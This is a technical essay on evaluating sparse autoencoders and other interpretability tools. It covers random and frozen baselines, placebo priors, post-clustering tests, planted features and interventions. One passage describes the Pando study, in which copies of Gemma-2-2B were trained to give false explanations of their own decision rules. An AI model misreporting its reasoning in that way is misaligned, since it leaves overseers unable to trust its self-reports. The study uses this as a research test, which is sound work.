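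However, no single baseline matches full training on every metric. Three of the four closest results come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which still allows substantial learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A latent can therefore move a long way towards a real feature and still count as softly frozen.

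Korznikov and colleagues prove that these directions have almost no chance of coming within the 0.8 limit of an arbitrary feature. That rules out close alignment with most features, but partial alignment is still possible and might be enough for editing and description. The causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 under a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a chosen direction, and was 0.55 with fully frozen directions. Learning the directions therefore seems to improve causal editing on this layer, even if they need not move far.

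The near-ties in causal editing on the other two layers are less informative. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would never change the target fact and would always preserve the others, so it would score about 0.5. The fully trained BatchTopK SAEs scored only 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 on Llama, so a baseline could nearly match them without changing any facts.

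Across all three layers, Korznikov and colleagues compared full training with the frozen versions 30 times on each of three metrics, using three random seeds. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, in 21 for sparse probing and in 20 for causal editing. With three seeds, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal. What an SAE learns does affect its scores, but it can achieve a large part of each score with much less learning than researchers might assume.

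Korznikov and colleagues anticipate the objection that latents may be meaningful as a group even if single latents aren't. They tested this by giving the probe five latents instead of one. For the SAE in the table, the gap between full training and the best baseline grew from 0.03 to 0.05, which gives the objection some support. They reply that the gap is still small, and that researchers usually label and steer latents one at a time.

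The best Frozen Decoder on layer 12 also borrowed some structure from the subject model. Its random directions came from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they pointed more often along directions in which the activations vary a lot. With directions drawn evenly from the whole space, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43, while the sparse probing score fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The covariance-matched baseline is a harder and often fairer comparison for learned directions, but it already includes information about the general shape of the activations.

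Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A separate experiment on artificial data with known true features also supports their criticism of reconstruction scores. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE, on the same data and with several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap between the SAE and the baselines on each metric instead of a single pass or fail.

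### How a circular finding can pass both controls

Neither control was designed to detect a prior that confirms itself. Suppose S²AE, the SAE trained on attention regions, has an mIoU of 0.56 with those regions. To run the randomised-model test, a researcher repeats the whole procedure on a random network, including building the regions from attention. That network's attention might be nearly even, so its regions would depend on tiny differences that the activations barely reflect. The mIoU might then be 0.40.

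Next, she trains S²AE on the real model with the encoder frozen at random values. The latents can no longer learn to fill the regions, and the mIoU is 0.42. S²AE passes both controls by a wide margin, but it could have passed them just as easily if the real model's attention grouped patches by colour rather than by object.

Both controls remove the borrowed signal's influence along with whatever else they randomise. Randomising the model also changes the prior, because a trained model's attention differs from a random one's. Freezing the encoder stops the prior from shaping when the latents are active. The score should therefore drop under both controls, whether or not the latents correspond to concepts. In terms of the likelihood definition, passing is about equally probable whether the claim is true or false.

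A circular finding won't always pass these controls. If an explainer can follow a random network's attention just as easily, its agreement with attention will stay high and the first control will reveal the problem. The result also depends on which part of the explainer is frozen. S²AE's penalties act on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. With the decoder frozen, the encoder could still follow the regions, so the mIoU might hardly fall. That result would show that a high mIoU doesn't require learned directions.

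The researcher could also keep the regions from the trained model and fit the SAE to a random network's activations on the same images. If the mIoU stayed high, visible properties such as colour and position would be enough to explain it. If it fell, the trained activations would contain something about the regions that the random ones lack, but this could still reflect attention rather than objects.

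Running the two controls together helps show where a score comes from. Suppose guessing scores 0.50 on a metric and a trained SAE on a trained model scores 0.90. Suppose also that the score is 0.84 for a trained SAE on a random model, 0.86 for a frozen SAE on a trained model, and 0.80 when both are random. Three quarters of the improvement over guessing, 0.30 of 0.40, requires neither a trained model nor a trained SAE. Only the remaining 0.10 could be evidence of learning, and the researcher would need several seeds to know whether that difference is reliable.

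The table shows which claims each pair of results can support. "Holds up" means that the score stays about the same on a random network, and "falls" means that it drops clearly on several random networks.

| Score on a random model | Trained explainer against a frozen one | What a researcher can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Clearly better | The finding depends on something the model learned, and the metric rewards something the explainer learned. If the explainer borrowed structure, both may be no more than the borrowed signal. |
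| Falls | About equal | The trained model's activations support the finding, but the score is no evidence for this explainer's particular latents or directions. |
| Holds up | Clearly better | The explainer learned something, possibly about the data or the network's design. The score is no evidence that training gave the model this structure. |
| Holds up | About equal | The score supports neither claim. The data, the network's design or the size of the dictionary may be enough to produce it. |
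| Falls only partly | Only slightly better | Only the differences from the controls can count as evidence, and only if they persist across seeds. |
| Has no meaning for a random model | Either result | The researcher can judge the explainer against its frozen version but needs another way to test whether the finding depends on what the model learned. |

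## Replacing the borrowed prior with a placebo

Randomising the subject model or the explainer also changes the borrowed prior, so neither control can show whether a good score comes from the borrowed information or from the penalty that applies it. A *placebo prior* separates these two effects. It has the same form and strength as the borrowed prior, but researchers build it from uninformative structure. Every explainer trains with the same penalty and the same number of groups, and only the source of the groups changes.

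The procedure below combines controls that researchers have published separately, and no published study seems to have run all of it on an SAE. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used one of these controls on *circuits*, small sets of connections inside a model that supposedly carry out a task. They drew 100 random circuits of a chosen size and tested whether a proposed circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than at least 90 per cent of random circuits would. To pass at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, the proposed circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

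The choice of random circuits changed one of their conclusions. Removing each of the four circuits that people had found in trained transformers did more damage than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could also include the proposed circuit's own connections, the circuit for completing Python documentation no longer passed this test. A placebo that accidentally contains some of the real signal is harder to beat, so researchers need to say what theirs leaves out.

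### Choosing and matching the groups

For S²AE, the SAE trained on attention regions, the groups could come from five sources:

- **The subject model's attention.** This is the borrowed prior.
- **Patch position alone.** These groups are compact blocks that ignore what the image contains.
- **Attention from a randomly initialised copy.** These groups reflect the network's design and whatever colour or position information passes through random layers.
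- **Attention maps from other images.** Each image gets the regions of another image with the same grid of patches. The regions have realistic shapes but fit the picture only by accident, for example because people tend to photograph objects in the centre.
- **Attention from another trained model.** This is a second informative source, not a placebo, and it gives the explainers something to agree on that the subject model did not produce.

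Liao and colleagues already drew maps from position alone and from attention alone, but compared them by eye and by silhouette score. The missing step is to train an SAE on each map.

The placebo groups also need to match the original groups in size, because an equal penalty coefficient does not guarantee an equal penalty. A random network's attention may be nearly even, and clustering nearly equal distances can produce one huge group and many single-patch groups. Suppose a latent fires on all 400 patches of an image. With 20 groups of 20 patches, its group penalty is 20 × √20 = 89.4 and its exclusive penalty is 89.4², or about 8,000. With one group of 381 patches and 19 single patches, the group penalty is √381 + 19 = 38.5 and the exclusive penalty is about 1,480, less than a fifth as much. The latent's IoU score also changes, from 0.05 with any of the equal groups to 0.95 with the huge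 one.

Yao and colleagues reduce the problem in MOSAIC by taking the square root of the share of a region's patches on which the latent fires. A latent that fires on every patch in a region then scores 1 for that region, whatever its size, and a latent that fires everywhere scores 20 in total under both divisions. But a latent that fires on a single patch scores 1 in a single-patch region and only 0.22 in a region of 20, so matching the sizes is still safer. One way is to record the sizes of the 20 real regions in each image and grow the placebo regions, patch by patch, to the same sizes. The researcher should then rebuild the real regions by the same method, or the two sets of regions will also differ in how they were clustered.

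### Scoring every explainer against every set of groups

After training, the researcher scores each explainer against all five sets of groups, including those not used to train it. The mIoU values in this table are invented. The last row shows results for an ordinary SAE without group penalties.

| Groups used in training | Scored on own attention | Scored on position | Scored on random copy | Scored on other images' maps | Scored on other model |
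|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own attention | **0.56** | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Position | 0.47 | **0.57** | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Random copy | 0.45 | 0.46 | **0.53** | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Other images' maps | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.41 | **0.47** | 0.43 |
| Other model | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 | **0.57** |
| None | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Attention groups raised mIoU from 0.44 to 0.56, a gain of 0.12. The explainer trained on the random copy's groups gained just as much on its own groups, from 0.41 to 0.53. The penalty therefore produces this gain even with a map that reflects nothing the model learned. A study with only the top and bottom rows would not show this.

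The *own-prior advantage* measures how well an explainer has learned the groups it trained on. It is the score on the diagonal minus the average of the other four group-trained explainers on the same groups. For the subject model's attention, this is

0.56 − (0.47 + 0.45 + 0.43 + 0.53)/4 = 0.56 − 0.47 = 0.09

The corresponding figures are 0.10 for position, 0.11 for the random copy, 0.06 for other images' maps and 0.11 for the other model. Every explainer learned its own prior, and real attention has no special advantage. If the table showed high scores on the diagonal and roughly equal scores elsewhere, the researcher could conclude only that training worked.

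The *off-diagonal gain* measures what the borrowed information adds. It compares the explainer trained on real attention with the three placebos on groups that none of them saw in training. On the other model's groups, it is

0.52 − (0.45 + 0.44 + 0.43)/3 = 0.52 − 0.44 = 0.08

This gain is evidence of information because the penalty was the same in all four cases and no explainer had learned the other model's regions. The subject model's attention must share something with the other model's attention that the placebos lack.

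The explainer trained on real attention should have no advantage on the placebo columns. In the table, it scores 0.47 on position groups, the same as the average of the other two placebo explainers, and there is no difference on the other two placebo columns either. If it had also scored higher on these columns, the researcher should suspect an unintended difference, such as masks of a more convenient size.

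An off-diagonal gain still doesn't show that the latents match objects. Two trained models may both group patches by colour, or both have attention sinks in the same places, and either would make their regions agree. The gain is more convincing if the second model has a different image encoder and different training data. Even then, it supports the claim that the attention carries a shared signal but doesn't show what the signal means.

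Metrics that don't use groups need only one column. In Yao and colleagues' ablation, the structure penalties alone lowered the corrected monosemanticity score. Without a placebo, one can't tell whether the attention regions caused the fall or any compact groups would have done the same. Their other objective, which matches each phrase to the region with the most attention, needs its own placebo, such as matching phrases to random regions of the same image. Alone, it raised the corrected score from 0.0139 to 0.0191 but lowered causal grounding from 0.048 to 0.039. Only combining the penalties with this objective improved both measures, and a run with random matches would show how much of that improvement depends on using attention to choose the region.

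### Why held-out images are not enough

The gain of 0.12 would probably be almost as large on images that none of the SAEs had trained on. As with the film-review explainer, the borrowed signal is also present in new data, because the researcher computes the new regions from the same model's attention. The explainers trained on position and on the random copy would keep their high scores too.

*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) describes a related failure in statistics, in which researchers cluster their data and then test whether the clusters have different averages. Clustering puts similar cases together, so the averages will differ even if the data contain no real groups. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) calls such differences an artefact of the clustering step.

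Splitting the data does not remove the circularity. Researchers can cluster one half, assign each case in the other half to the nearest cluster, and run the test on that second half. Gao and colleagues found that this still produces far too many false positives, because the assignment uses the same values that the test then compares. Attention regions for held-out images have a similar flaw, because the researcher draws them from those images' own attention.

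### Tests after clustering

An ordinary test calculates how often a difference this large would occur by chance. Gao and colleagues correct for the clustering by calculating this only among data sets that produce the same clusters. To find these data sets, they move the two clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their averages, and work out at which distances the algorithm would still find the same two clusters.

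Suppose each case has two measurements, the difference between the cluster averages has a standard error of 1 on each, and the observed distance is 3.0. Without real groups, the probability of a distance of at least 3.0 is e^(−3.0²/2) = 0.011, which looks significant. But suppose the algorithm finds these two clusters only when they are at least 2.8 apart. The probability of that is e^(−2.8²/2) = 0.020, so the corrected p-value is 0.011/0.020, or about 0.56. This means that even without real groups, the distance would be at least 3.0 in more than half of the cases where the algorithm finds these clusters.

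They also applied the test to gene activity in 600 immune cells of a single type. Clustering divided the cells into three groups, and an ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair. The corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. With 200 cells from each of three real types, the corrected p-values were still about 10⁻²⁸ or smaller. However, the correction can greatly reduce the test's power. In measurements of penguins, it gave large p-values for three pairs of clusters that contained different species and looked clearly separate.

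The exact test assumes independent cases with Gaussian noise whose variance is known or at least not underestimated. It also requires a distance that depends only on the differences between the cases' measurements. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to the merging steps, which allows valid p-values with any rule for measuring the distance between clusters.

Image patches don't meet these assumptions, because neighbouring patches resemble each other, attention has already mixed information between them, and S²AE's distance comes from attention weights, not from differences between activation vectors. Even a valid p-value would show only that two regions have different average activations, which could happen just because one is green and the other brown.

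### Data thinning

*Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) splits each observation instead of the set of observations. To split a count, one can toss a coin for every event, so a count of 12 might become 7 and 5. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the two parts are independent. Researchers can then cluster the first parts and test the clusters on the second parts without having to assign new cases to clusters.

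For a Gaussian measurement x with noise variance σ², the equal split is

x₁ = x/2 + e and x₂ = x/2 − e

where e is random noise with variance σ²/4. The covariance of the two parts is σ²/4 minus the variance of e, so they are independent only if the researcher knows σ². If she assumes a variance of 1 when it is really 2, the parts have a correlation of 0.33, and some of the double dipping returns. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) adds that the resulting error estimates are unbiased only on average over hypothetical data sets, not for the particular data set at hand.

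Thinning does little against borrowed structure. A network normally produces the same activations each time it processes the same image, so there is no measurement noise with a known distribution to split. More importantly, both parts keep the same underlying mean. If attention consistently favours colour, that bias is in both x₁ and x₂. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that ordinary sample splitting and thinning are special cases of one principle. Sample splitting has the same weakness against borrowed structure.

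### Permutation tests

A permutation test compares a result with what the same analysis gives after shuffling the data to break the relation being tested. It needs no formula for the noise, but it assumes that the shuffled versions would be just as likely as the real one if the claim were false. Shuffling individual patches between groups would violate this assumption. It would produce scattered groups that hardly any latent could fill, so real regions would do better simply because they are connected. Shuffling whole maps between images of the same size is fairer because it preserves the regions' shapes.

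The researcher also has to decide whether to shuffle the maps before or after training. Shuffling before training tests what the real maps contribute, provided that the score doesn't use the maps. Every shuffle needs a new SAE, though, and it takes at least 19 placebo SAEs to reach a p-value of 0.05. Shuffling after training takes much less compute, because she can score the SAE trained on attention against 999 shuffled sets of maps, which could give a p-value as low as 0.001. But that SAE was trained to follow each image's own regions, so it would pass even if those regions were meaningless.

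Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) use a similar comparison in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* to find which parts of an input matter. They replace a part with plausible but uninformative content and test whether the model's output on the original input was unusually high by comparison. In a photograph with two impalas, the attribution method LIME highlighted the one on the left. Replacing it lowered the probability of "impala" only from 0.904 to 0.898, while replacing the one on the right lowered it to 0.307.

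Burns and colleagues also explain why testing the hypothesis of "no effect at all" would be useless. Almost any change to an input changes a neural network's output slightly, so that hypothesis is false before anyone tests it. Group penalties likewise always change an SAE somehow. The useful comparison is with an uninformative replacement, which must resemble data the model could have been trained on.

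A small p-value does not show that an effect is large. Yao and colleagues used a permutation test for causal grounding, in which the structure penalties alone gave a quarter of the ordinary SAE's score but a lower p-value (0.0003 against 0.0009).

### How much the researcher's choices matter

None of these tests corrects for a researcher's freedom to try several settings and report the best. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much a finding can vary when every setting is defensible. The study searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that identifies the recipient in a sentence such as "John gave an apple to". It varied seven choices, including the search method, the metric and the way of disabling components, using only options from published software. Fixed code then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, describing where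 in the model the behaviour takes place and how many components it involves.

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Two combinations picked at random disagreed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, that the behaviour was in the early layers, made up only 41.1 per cent of the statements, and the second most common was that it was in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. Using a single metric reduced the disagreement only to 59.4 per cent. Fixing the random seed, which determined the test prompts, hardly reduced it, so getting the same answer with five different seeds would show very little about the analysis's stability.

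Mahale also compared the circuits with random ones of the same sizes, and the results show why a placebo has to match on size at every step. With all sizes pooled, the real circuits seemed less stable than the random ones, disagreeing in 73.2 per cent of pairs against 67.7 per cent. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model, so all such circuits produce the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the real ones were more stable, disagreeing in 27.5 per cent of pairs against 42.3 per cent for the random ones.

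The study covers one model and one task. Its rule for choosing a circuit's size found no acceptable circuit in 0.3 per cent of cases with one metric and 77.9 per cent with another, so its exclusions were uneven. The exact percentages may not carry over to SAEs, but the reversal could happen in any comparison where the conditions differ in size.

The way a program breaks ties can make two models appear to agree. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) looked for shared circuits in two transformers trained to predict steps in simple proofs, one of them with 75 per cent of its weights set to zero. The two models' most important attention heads overlapped a lot when a fixed rule broke ties between equal scores, and much less when ties were broken at random. If 100 heads tie for ten places in each of two unrelated models, a program that always takes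 the first ten on its list will pick the same ten in both. If it picked at random, the models would share one on average. Clustering a random network's nearly even attention could produce many such ties.

### Planning the comparison

Before training, the researcher should write down the main metric, the number of groups, the clustering method, the rule for ties, the penalty coefficients and the seeds. For S²AE, the settings include 20 groups, a spatial exponent of 0.02, and penalty coefficients of 0.1 for exclusive sparsity and 0.01 for group sparsity. Liao and colleagues chose the exponent by looking at real attention maps, so reusing it for the placebos could put them at a disadvantage. A researcher who tunes any setting for real attention should spend the same effort tuning it for every placebo, using images left out of the final table.

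Even with equal coefficients, one SAE can have more active latents or larger masks than another. Adjusting the coefficients to remove these differences would make the penalties unequal. She can keep the coefficients fixed for the main table, then repeat the comparison among latents with similar mask sizes, on SAEs with about the same number of active latents. The mismatch can be large. The corrected monosemanticity score in MOSAIC leaves out latents with large masks, and in one experiment by Yao and colleagues on the model Gemma, it covered 5 per cent of the ordinary SAE's active latents and 96 per cent of the full method's. The average score rose from 0.0130 to 0.0233, but the first figure covers a small, unusual minority of active latents and the second covers nearly all of them.

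Researchers should estimate uncertainty from repeated training runs, since the thousands of latents in one SAE are not independent. If three seeds give off-diagonal gains of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean gain is about 0.03 to 0.13. Every condition should use the same three seeds, so that researchers can calculate the gain within each seed before averaging.

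She should also vary the choices a reasonable colleague might have made differently. Using 10, 20 or 40 groups, an exponent of 0.01 or 0.02, and attention from one layer or all layers gives 12 combinations. With five sources of groups and three seeds, that comes to 180 SAEs, so she may have to use smaller dictionaries or vary one choice at a time. The 12 gains are not independent samples, so Mahale calculates no p-values across combinations. But a gain that stays between 0.05 and 0.09 in all 12 is much stronger evidence than one that reaches 0.08 at the published setting and disappears with 40 groups.

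## Testing against evidence that does not depend on the borrowed signal

A placebo comparison can show that the subject model's attention carries information, but not what that information is about. To test whether latents follow objects, or whether an explainer marks the words behind a verdict, researchers need evidence independent of the borrowed signal. They can use human labels, features or rules they planted themselves, interventions on the model, and repeated runs. Any of these can still share a source with the prior, sometimes in ways that are hard to see.

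### Human labels

*Network Dissection* (2017) compares the units of an image network with Broden, a set of images with pixel-level labels for colours, textures, objects and scenes. It records each unit's activations on every image and enlarges the activation maps to the size of the labels. The longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), sets a threshold for each unit that only 0.5 per cent of its activations exceed. The positions above the threshold form the unit's mask, and the unit's score for a concept is the intersection over union (IoU) of this mask and the concept's label mask over the whole data set. A unit counts as a detector if this score is above 0.04, according to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022).

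*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the IoU cut-off of 0.04 is surprisingly low and is given without justification. It is low partly because a small mask limits the IoU. If a concept covers 5 per cent of the total image area and a unit's mask covers 0.5 per cent, the IoU can't exceed 0.005/0.05 = 0.1, even if the unit fires only on that concept. A random mask of the same size would score about 0.0046, so 0.04 is roughly nine times chance. But both the maximum and the chance level depend on the size of the concept, so one cut-off can't suit every concept. Anyone who scores SAE latents this way should report both values next to the IoU, choose each latent's best concept on one half of the images, and measure the overlap on the other half.

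For S²AE, this test would replace the attention regions with outlines drawn by people. Liao and colleagues describe a latent in an ordinary SAE that fires on both a park bench and the grass. A human outline of the bench leaves out the grass regardless of what the model attends to, so S²AE could fail the test. However, most objects are compact, and S²AE's penalties produce compact masks from any compact map. Its score could therefore rise even if attention contributed nothing, so the fair comparison is with an SAE trained on blocks of neighbouring patches.

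A model may also divide images in ways that no labeller would. Liao and colleagues want to find concepts such as "throwing" and "happy", which depend on body parts or facial expressions. A latent for throwing might fire on an arm and a ball, and so score badly against separate outlines of people and balls. *Network Dissection* acknowledges that a unit for a concept missing from Broden won't score well. A low score may therefore mean only that the label is missing, though a high score is good evidence that a latent matches a human concept. Neither score shows whether the network uses the latent in the way the label suggests.

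Human labels are expensive, so researchers often evaluate latents with another network, such as a segmentation model, which outlines objects, or an embedding model like SigLIP2, which supplied S²AE's monosemanticity scores. The second network has no access to the subject model's attention, but it may have learned from similar data. If fish usually appear in anglers' hands in both networks' training photographs, both may treat the hand and the fish as one object, and the second network will give a high score to a latent that mixes them. The models that named S²AE's latents were also from the same family as the subject model, Qwen.

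A researcher can check the judge by asking people to rate about 100 latents from each SAE. The judge's overall error rate matters less than whether its errors favour one SAE. If it mistakenly approves 5 per cent of the ordinary SAE's latents and 15 per cent of the new one's, a 10-point gain for the new SAE may not reflect any real improvement.

### Planted features

When researchers generate artificial data, they know which features an SAE should recover. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each sample was a sum of about 20 of these features at varying strengths. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the total number of features and the approximate number in each sample. Nobody knows either number for a real model.

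In the more realistic version, some features were active in one sample in 16 and others in only one in 300,000. All four types of SAE reached an explained variance of 0.71. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them very common, while TopK recovered 43 per cent.

This is partly because the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing nine features in ten. Explained variance also did not reveal that TopK had found about five times as many features as the others.

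When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter rule, which allows exactly 20 active latents per sample, whereas BatchTopK requires only an average of 20. The stricter rule suits these data because most samples contain between 15 and 25 features, but it does not suit data in which the number varies widely. A method can therefore score well on a test with planted features because its prior resembles the program that generated the data.

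In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and added more of the structure that researchers expect in real models. Some features tend to occur together. Others form trees in which, for example, "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't both be active. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents because real models probably also have more features than an SAE has latents. The F1 score measures how accurately each latent fires when its closest planted feature is active.

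| Method | Result on the planted features |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Best match in the standard test, with F1 up to about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs | Nearly equal to each other in F1 at 20 to 25 active latents, and close in reconstruction |
| Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks its latents one after another | Best reconstruction, but a poor match |
| Standard SAE with an L1 penalty | Directions closest to the true ones when the strength of each feature varies a lot |
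| Logistic regression probes trained on the true labels | F1 of 0.974 |

The probes were trained on the correct answers, so they aren't a fair comparison, but they show that the information was there to find. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, which made the features interfere more with each other, the Matching Pursuit SAE's reconstruction improved while its match with the true features got worse. Stronger correlations between features also raised the explained variance of SAEs and slightly lowered their F1, which fits earlier evidence that SAEs merge features that occur together. A prior that groups activations could encourage the same merging.

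Matryoshka SAEs ranked first here but were among the three that failed in Korznikov and colleagues' test. They kept their lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the trees, which suggests that the lead does not come from the trees favouring nested dictionaries that put general concepts first. The two tests differ in many other ways, including the size of the dictionary relative to the number of features. A ranking from one artificial data set may not hold on another, let alone on a real model.

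SynthSAEBench represents every feature as a fixed direction, which is the main assumption that SAEs make. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore present it as a minimum standard. An SAE that fails even when this assumption is true is unlikely to work on a real model, but passing does not show that it will work where the assumption is false.

Testing S²AE would take a richer data set than SynthSAEBench, which produces single activation vectors with no attention between them. The designer would have to decide whether the planted concepts fill the attention regions. If they always did, the test would almost certainly favour the prior, so it would be better to plant some concepts that fit the regions and others that cut across them. Suppose S²AE recovers 80 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second, while an ordinary SAE recovers 50 per cent of each. Which method is better would then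 depend on how often concepts fit the regions in a real model, which can't be determined from the artificial data.

### Planted rules in language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted decision rules in 720 copies of the language model Gemma-2-2B. They trained each copy to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields, such as colour and horsepower. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the fields. They also trained a third of the copies to explain their true rule and another third to give a false explanation based on other fields. The remaining third had no training in explanation.

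Every method got the same ten examples of a model's decisions, and most also got the output of one tool. A language model then wrote the rule it inferred, and another applied that rule to 90 new inputs. A *black-box* baseline used no internal information, so any gain over it had to come from the tool. The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly. The last column gives the F1 score for naming the right fields, for models with no training in explanation.

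| Method | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation | Right fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP (relevance patching, related to gradients) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| SAE latents ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens (each layer read through the output layer) | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Similarity of activations to input tokens | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 62.4 |
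| Circuit tracer | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Black box: ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Black box: examples and the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Black box: vote among decision trees that fit the examples | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |
| Black box: most similar example | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 | not scored |

Only RelP and the plain gradient consistently beat the ten examples alone. When a model's explanations of itself were truthful, asking it directly worked best. A study that tested tools only on such models, without a black-box baseline, could have credited a tool with information available by asking the model.

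Zhong and colleagues also used the car models to examine what each tool's scores depended on. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in RelP's scores, 19 per cent in the gradient's, and no more than about 2 per cent in those of the SAE methods and the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, so they reflected the contents of the task rather than how the model decided.

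These results support borrowing from gradients more than they support the SAEs. But the SAEs came from an existing collection and were trained before the rules were planted, so they may have had no latents for those rules. Accuracy also depends on how well a language model can use each tool's output. The vote among decision trees used nothing from inside the model, yet it came within about three points of RelP in every column of predictions because it assumed the right kind of rule.

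### Interventions

Overlap only compares two descriptions of the same activations, so a latent's label should also be tested by intervention. Suppose a latent is thought to represent "cat" in a photograph of a cat on a sofa. A researcher can switch it off and ask the model which animal and which piece of furniture are in the photograph. If the label is right, the model's confidence in its first answer should fall and its second answer should hardly change. S²AE's penalties reward neither result, so a latent that only follows the colour of the cat's fur could have a high IoU with the cat's region and still fail this test. As a control, the researcher should switch off another latent that is about equally active on the same patches.

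Removing a latent and measuring the effect on the output is a less independent test if gradients shaped the explainer, because a gradient SAE already favours latents whose removal affects the output. The researcher can instead compare latents with equally large gradients. If removing the "cat" latent changes answers about animals far more than answers about furniture, and removing an equally influential latent doesn't, the SAE's general preference for influential latents can't explain the difference.

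Scores built on interventions can also be poor measures, even without a borrowed prior. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested two such scores on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. One, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), starts with a deliberately biased probe, for example one trained only on male doctors and female nurses. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin added an "oracle" SAE with the true directions and activations. When SCR removed ten latents, it ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When it removed 500, better SAEs tended to get lower scores (rank correlation −0.64).

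One possible reason is that the oracle needs only one latent for the unwanted feature, so removing ten also removes nine others that the probe may need. When 50 or more latents were removed, the other score, Targeted Probe Perturbation, fell as SAEs trained for longer. Both scores measure the effect on a probe, not on the subject model's answers. In the same tests, sparse probing, which involves no intervention, agreed better with the ground truth. An intervention is strong evidence only if a correct explanation would score well on it, and planted features are one way to check that.

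A claim about a whole mechanism needs more than one intervention. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) treat an explanation as a program whose steps correspond to parts of the network. They check whether each step gives the same result as its part of the network, and whether the network's output stays the same when the step replaces that part. They also test the steps in sequence, because errors can build up. Five steps that are each wrong 2 per cent of the time could together be wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

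The checks use unseen inputs and give a confidence interval for the error rate. For example, if none of 300 inputs fails, the error rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the comparison needs functions that translate activations into the program's symbols. These functions resemble probes, so they can also learn the answer themselves.

### Predictions fixed in advance

Researchers can also change the input, predicting how the model will behave in an unfamiliar situation and then checking. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that correct predictions about unseen data give stronger grounds for confidence in a theory, and that AI researchers rarely make such predictions. For an explainer with borrowed structure, the prediction must be about the model's behaviour, not the explainer's agreement with attention.

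Tests should also use inputs on which rival explanations disagree. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In training, a model could get every answer right either by checking that a string had equally many opening and closing brackets or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "))((", which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule. All the models were at least 99 per cent accurate on ordinary strings, but they gave different answers on these.

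On ordinary strings, some attention heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Information about attention improved predictions of which models would follow the rule, even when the researchers already knew settings such as the number of layers.

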